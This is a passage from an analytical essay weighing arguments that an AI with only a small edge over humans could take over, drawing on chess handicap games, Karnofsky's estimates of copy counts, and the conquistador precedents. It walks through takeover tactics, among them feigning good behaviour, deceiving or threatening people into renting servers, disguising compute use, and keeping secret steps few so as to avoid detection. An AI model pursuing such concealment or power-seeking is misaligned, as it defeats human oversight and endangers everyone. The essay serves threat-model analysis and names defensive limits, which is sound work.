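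In chess, machines long ago passed human experts and kept improving. Lee, the journalist who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the program Stockfish a rating of 3,545 and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2,839, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect this share of the points, where a draw counts as half:

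E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The 706-point rating gap gives Stockfish an expected score of E ≈ 0.98 per game, so Carlsen could expect about two points from a hundred games. The figure is approximate because Stockfish earned its rating against other programs.

Lee thinks this gap has misled people. Chess has simple rules and both players can see the whole board, so a program can always improve with better algorithms and more computing power. Inventing something or running an organization depends more on knowledge, much of which exists only in private databases and people's heads. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for the light bulb. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, so Lee expects many AIs with different strengths, owned by the organizations that have the relevant knowledge. He thinks armies and weapons makers are unlikely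 to share their knowledge with a rogue AI.

One of Lee's readers replied that the physical world follows rules too, and that chess has far too many positions for a program to search them all. Programs therefore rely on learned judgment, as people do. AI also beats almost all humans at StarCraft, a video game that hides much of the map.

The reply deals well with hidden information but less well with Lee's point about trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and each game took very little compute. An AI has no comparable way to practice taking over a society, unless simulated people turn out to behave enough like real ones.

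The fundraising experiment is some evidence against Lee's position. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model given only a written instruction about strategy, raised more than canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Lee also suspected that on many tasks AI would level off around human performance once it reached the frontier of human knowledge. That may still prove true of forecasting, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that no human had solved.

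### Winning without a rook

An AI seeking power would start at a disadvantage, and a 98% score with equal pieces doesn't show how well a stronger player can overcome one. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have tested this by removing some of its pieces before the game. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports the first two matches in the table. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to tune the program, reports the games with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

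| Leela gives up | Human opponents | Time allowed | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Short | 30% |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Short | 68% |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | A few minutes | 88% |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | A few minutes | 68% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | A few minutes | 75% |
| A rook | 17 club players and masters in Jerusalem | 90 minutes or more | 71% |
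| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | A few minutes | 41% |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and Leela played both with the same handicap, but its training differed. Navara faced a strong ordinary version, while Liang faced one specially trained to play with missing pieces. A program could therefore be very strong at normal chess and still be poor at winning from a bad position. The same may be true of an AI that is excellent at ordinary work but has never practiced gaining power from a weak starting point.

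More thinking time helped the humans considerably. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela without a rook performed at a rating of 2,909 when its opponents had only a few minutes for the whole game. When they had at least 90 minutes, and Leela still moved quickly, its performance fell to 2,321. The players in Jerusalem were much weaker than the grandmasters, but with more time they scored slightly better against Leela. Even so, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Leela kept the games complicated and waited for mistakes. If contests for power are similar, an AI would gain most where people have to decide quickly, and rules that delay irreversible decisions would protect them.

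Skill could not make up for every handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to outscore Leela over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight as a handicap. Several grandmasters and international masters failed, but Xiong won by 20 points to 14.

These handicaps are also small compared with the one an AI would face. By the usual values (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), each side starts with 39 points of material. Without a rook, Leela still has 34, or 87% of what its opponent has. An AI that starts with only a chat window is closer to a player with only a king, who cannot checkmate an opponent at any level of skill.

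But an AI could gain resources by persuading or paying someone who already has them, which no chess program can do. Its opponents would also have options that chess players lack, such as changing the rules in the middle of the game or switching the AI off.

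## The reply that a small edge over humans is enough

Proponents of the any-channel argument reply that an AI could take over with only a modest advantage over humans. The advantage might be numbers, speed, some exceptional talent, or slightly better odds in each of many contests. The AI would not need to be nearly omnipotent, they say, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster from a losing position without being omniscient. If they are right, critics have attacked an assumption the argument doesn't need, and the capability threshold for takeover could be close to the human level.

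### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous, but argues that AIs no more capable than people could also defeat humanity if they tried, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside why they would want to.

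The argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a company trains a system that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critical commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the figures behind the estimate: about 10³⁰ operations to train the system, and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the system could run this many copies for a year:

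10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

Karnofsky points out that several hundred million AI copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, so there might soon be billions. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

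One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AI copies to behave well while companies give them more and more work, and to use that time to acquire property where they are safe from shutdown. They could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting servers in their own names. They could also make a company's machines look busy with the company's work. Human criminals already do things like this, so no step requires superhuman ability, although any of them could go wrong.

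### Whether the chips could run them

Nintil objects that Karnofsky counts operations but ignores memory. If operations were the only limit, the 1,024 chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-3 could have run about 125,000 copies of it at once. But each copy needs 350 gigabytes of memory and each chip had at most 32, so the chips could hold only about 90 copies. Nintil allows for a further hundredfold gain from more efficient software, but the total is still far below Karnofsky's several hundred million.

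Newer estimates take memory into account. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an October 2026 report estimating that 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents could run at once on memory shipped through 2027. With efficient open models, the number is in the billions. That is roughly the population Karnofsky imagined, about nine years earlier than he imagined it, but running it would take all the world's AI chips rather than one company's training cluster. Those chips belong to many competing owners, who also need them for other work. Nor can the agents replace any remote worker, since none of the models Hong tested at Epoch met its standard for employees.

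Estimates for a single company vary widely. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to be able to run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6% of its computing power. That would equal 50 million people in hours of thought. *Counting AGIs* quotes other predictions that range from a few million copies to perhaps 100 million human equivalents. But Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) noted that dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers, while Epoch's own method gives around 500 times as many.

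Even 100,000 skilled workers could staff a very large company, so the lowest estimate doesn't remove the threat. Nintil accepts Karnofsky's conclusion anyway, on the grounds that one fast system with a perfect memory and superior planning would be enough. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* also finds the conclusion plausible without hundreds of millions of copies. But a single system that plans better than any group of people has more than human-level ability, so this defence is less modest than Karnofsky's version.

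### Getting the copies to work together

Extra copies of an AI help only if they can divide the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research may not divide well. Twice as many factories can produce twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* imagines a manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly gains a million employees. The manager would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before most of the employees could do anything useful. More capable AIs might supervise the rest, though, and some tasks, such as searching software for security holes, presumably divide much better than others.

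The copies would also have to agree to act against people. Karnofsky assumes this in his scenario, where AIs around the world coordinate, including most of those that humans rely on for help. The assumption also answers the objection that AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would keep each other in check, since it puts them on the same side. But if a large share of them stay loyal to their owners, humans have a huge AI workforce too, and comparing the number of AIs with the number of humans no longer predicts who wins.

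A large conspiracy is also hard to hide. Suppose 300 million copies know about the plan, and each has a one in 100 million chance per day of giving it away. They would average three leaks a day, with about a 5% chance of a day without one. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble, but doubts that these incidents would make the world stop using AI. He may be right, since people have to believe a warning before they act on it. The plan would then depend on people's complacency about the warnings as well as on the number of AIs.

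Competition between countries could help or hinder an AI takeover. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* predicts that the United States and China will compete fiercely for chips and territory before human-level AI arrives, and may sabotage each other's projects. Each might also build hardened research sites with their own power supply and an isolated, nationalistic staff. Such a site would make an excellent headquarters for a rebellion by the AIs inside it.

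### Superiority in one or two respects

Yudkowsky and Soares base their version on the quality of the mind. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, since groups of people have repeatedly come to dominate others through fairly small leads in science, technology and planning, despite having much the same kind of brain. They add that small advantages can compound very quickly, and that the likely advantages of AI "look anything but small".

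One of those advantages is speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed 1,000 sequential transistor steps to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares use this calculation to illustrate what physics allows, not to forecast how any particular machine will work.

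A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people has an enormous advantage over them. Evidence that AI will have such advantages doesn't show that a small edge would be enough, although both claims may be true. Speed also helps less when the machine acts through a narrow channel. If a reader takes a day to answer a message, the machine waits the equivalent of 27 years at human speed. It can prepare for every answer it can think of, but it can't find out which one is coming. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of AI instances to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world may limit them.

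### Human feats that look like magic

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 LessWrong post, answers the critics with examples of what a few humans can already do. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York, with the right number of windows, after 20 minutes in a helicopter. Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents at once while blindfolded. The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers by phone to surrender. The post argues that a superintelligent AI would surprise people much more, and that locking it in is a poor plan.

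Commenters found ordinary explanations for most of these feats. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel in his absence, and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff, so Guzmán had money and an organization that a confined AI would lack. If police had surrounded the robbers, Voss probably only had to persuade them to do what was already in their interest. The video of Rainbolt collects his best guesses, and dozens of players are better than he is. Strong chess players learn to picture positions in their heads anyway, so playing blindfolded adds less difficulty than it seems to.

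Computers can also do several of these things already. Programs trained on Rainbolt's game have beaten him for years, any camera can record a skyline, and a chess engine doesn't need to see a board. None of this has given a machine power over anyone. A defender of the post replied that one AI could combine all these talents. This is a reasonable extrapolation, since today's models have expert knowledge of many subjects, but a mind with every rare human talent would have a very large edge over humans.

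A better example from the comments is Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. His case shows that a human can sometimes get around confinement by persuasion, but not how often, since we rarely hear about prisoners whose guards ignored them. Role-play experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, are weak evidence too, because the gatekeeper has nothing real to lose.

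### When small advantages add up

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* also makes a statistical argument based on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The post assumes that each 1,500-point rise in a player's rating triples their team's odds of winning. An average player has a rating of about 2,000 and the best have about 14,000, a gap of eight such steps. Replacing an average player with one of the best would therefore raise a team's odds from even to 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The post concludes that an opponent who consistently makes slightly better choices should terrify us.

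But 6,561 to 1 is the advantage of the best player in the world over an average one. Someone with a slight edge might win 55% of the time, which takes only about 270 extra points on this scale. It would take almost 44 such edges added together to match the best player's advantage.

A slight edge can still be decisive if there are enough contests. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, and whoever wins the majority prevails. The AI needs at least 51 wins, and its chance of getting them is:

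Σ C(101, j) × 0.55ʲ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.84, summed over j from 51 to 101

Here C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose which j contests the AI wins. The chance of prevailing rises with the number of contests:

| Contests | AI's chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A secret plan works differently, because one failure can ruin it. If a plan has 100 steps and each carries a 1% risk of exposure, the chance that it stays hidden throughout is:

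0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Human conspirators who ran a 2% risk at each step would stay hidden only 13% of the time. The AI is almost three times as likely to stay hidden, but people still catch it more often than not. For a 90% chance of staying hidden, it would have to reduce the risk to about 0.1% per step.

The majority calculation suits competition in which each loss does little harm and gains accumulate. A company run by AI could lose 45 of every 100 deals and still outgrow its rivals, much as Patel expects automated firms to do. Gains can also compound: a gambler who wins 55% of even-money bets, and stakes a tenth of their money each time, will typically have about 150 times as much after 1,000 bets. But somebody has to keep accepting the bets, and none of the forecasters Dominus checked could reliably beat the market price.

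The exposure calculation applies to theft, sabotage, and the secret purchase of servers, where a single discovery could lead people to shut the system down. It also applies to Karnofsky's hidden headquarters until the headquarters can defend itself. Hacking can resemble either case, because an attacker can keep trying after a thousand failures that nobody notices, but perhaps after only one that somebody does.

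An AI with a small edge would therefore do best to gain as much as it could openly and legally, and to keep the secret part of its plan short. With ten secret steps instead of 100, it would stay hidden about 90% of the time. Such a plan might look like ordinary business success for years.

Both calculations assume that the events are independent. If all 101 contests depend on the same weakness, winning most of them is hardly more likely than winning one. People also learn from defeat. The elite debaters who lost to AI in the British experiments did better after studying how it argued, though they still lost.

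### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the historical case for the small-edge reply in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts. He challenges the idea that an AI starting with few resources would need godlike technology to overcome the rest of the world. His examples are the Spanish conquerors Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque.

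| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | At least 80,000 warriors by the end | Some of the Inca generals | Allies from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Smallpox during the war | Already under way when he arrived | Played no part |
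| Weapons | Steel armor, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Better ships, but sometimes fewer cannons than the enemy |
| Duration | About two years | Four decades until Spain's control was complete | About seven years |

Kokotajlo says Cortés had about 500 men and 13 horses, while Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, from a history textbook, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannons. By either count, his force was tiny compared with an empire of several million people.

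But Cortés had far more than 500 men for the final assault on that empire's capital, Tenochtitlán. He had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later that year, Kokotajlo concludes that military takeover is largely a matter of convincing people to obey you. A conqueror can start small, win a battle, recruit allies, and use them to win the next one. Kokotajlo suggests that in a future war, the side with AI advisers might win, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

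This makes the precedent more relevant to a system that can only communicate by text, since alliances mattered more than the Spaniards' own numbers. It also shows how much Cortés depended on the situation he found. A commenter on the talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* by the historian Matthew Restall, pointed out that many native peoples were hostile to each other and were looking for allies, especially against the strongest local power. The Spaniards supplied some of the means for a revolt that others had reasons to join. An AI would likewise need armed groups that preferred accepting its help to uniting against it.

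Another commenter compared conquest to an epidemic. If each ally recruits 1.1 more on average, one ally leads to about 117 new allies in the fiftieth round of recruitment, but if each recruits 0.9, the alliance dies out. A small difference in skill could therefore have an enormous effect if it raises that average above one. But such growth eventually stops. A third commenter estimated that premodern empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation.

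The choice of examples might also exaggerate the chance of success, because people remember the conquerors who won. Kokotajlo replied that three such victories by neighboring countries within a few decades are unlikely to be luck, and that the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end, and Cortés almost lost his whole force several times. If many small forces each have a modest chance of conquering an empire, some will succeed, but any given one will probably fail.

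One reader asked why small organizations don't take over weak countries today, and suggested that powerful states might punish them. An AI would face the same obstacle, at least until it had powerful states on its side.

### Whether the Spaniards' edge was cognitive

The conquests support the any-channel argument only if better thinking helped to cause them. Disease is one rival explanation. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán in 1521 and did as much as military resources and strategy to help Cortés take the city. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too, and arrived only after he had held the emperor hostage and fought his way out of the capital. Disease also played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso only tried to hold ports, so his case can't show that a small force could have conquered a whole empire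 without an epidemic.

Weapons are another explanation. At the talk, a questioner suggested that armor the Aztecs could not pierce was, in effect, a godlike power. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that plenty of them died in battle. He still thinks technology was essential, but he argues that it wasn't enough. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it, and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. That seems plausible, but it is untested.

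Kokotajlo guesses, as a non-expert, that the missing factor is strategic and diplomatic cunning. The Spaniards knew when they could break a promise and which outrages people would tolerate, while the Incas failed to foresee that Pizarro would kidnap their emperor at a meeting. He attributes this cunning to experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Literacy is a less likely source, since Pizarro couldn't read and the Aztecs had writing.

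If Kokotajlo is right, the conquerors had an advantage in practice, not intelligence, over the people they conquered. He suggests that an AI's intelligence might substitute for experience, and models do learn from an enormous record of human politics. Still, Leela's special training for games with missing pieces suggests that general skill can't always replace practice. Kokotajlo also argues that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion would be even stronger, because they won without one. That would strengthen the claim that small forces can conquer large ones, but it would remove the evidence that they do it by being slightly cleverer.

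The conquerors also had bodies, swords and the backing of distant kings. They could seize an emperor in person. An AI that could act only through a chat window would need someone else to do that, and would have to keep that person loyal through text.

### What the reply costs

The small-edge reply answers the charge of near-omnipotence, since Karnofsky's AIs are about as clever as people and Kokotajlo's conquerors were people. But it replaces extra intelligence with other advantages, which the AI must have or get. Karnofsky's argument needs a great many copies that can communicate and stay on the same side, and Cortés needed access to people with armies. The majority calculation needs time for many contests, and opponents who keep competing after they start to lose. Nintil's argument needs only one system, but assumes a society where anyone with an internet connection can rent computers and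 hire strangers.

Most of these advantages depend on the channel. Suppose 100 million copies share a chat window that carries 50 words every 90 seconds, roughly the pace at which the AI in the British experiments lost its lead over the coached debaters. If they took turns, each copy could send 50 words once every 285 years. They could work together on a single message instead, but adding copies can't raise the limit set by the channel. A printed report that one engineer reads and then burns limits them even more.

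The small-edge reply therefore doesn't support the any-channel argument itself. It supports the claim that a system only slightly better than people could take over through some channels, given enough copies, time and access. The power a system gains then depends on at least five things:

P(c, k, n, t, a)

Here c and k are capability and channel as before, n is the number of cooperating copies, t is the time they have, and a is their access to money, machines and people. A low c may be enough if n, t and a are high. That doesn't show that a low c is enough through every channel, or that people can't keep n, t and a low.

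Someone can consistently hold both views if the required capability is modest for a wide channel and rises as the channel narrows. But if a small edge works only with many copies, long periods and broad access, then limits on copying, audits of what AIs buy, and a ban on private messages between them could all prevent a takeover by a slightly superhuman system. A proponent who uses the small-edge reply against the charge of omnipotence therefore can't call such limits useless, unless they assume a far more capable mind and defend that assumption separately.

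Karnofsky would answer that people won't keep the limits in place, because it is profitable to run AIs in huge numbers and connect them to everything. This prediction about companies and governments has some support. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.
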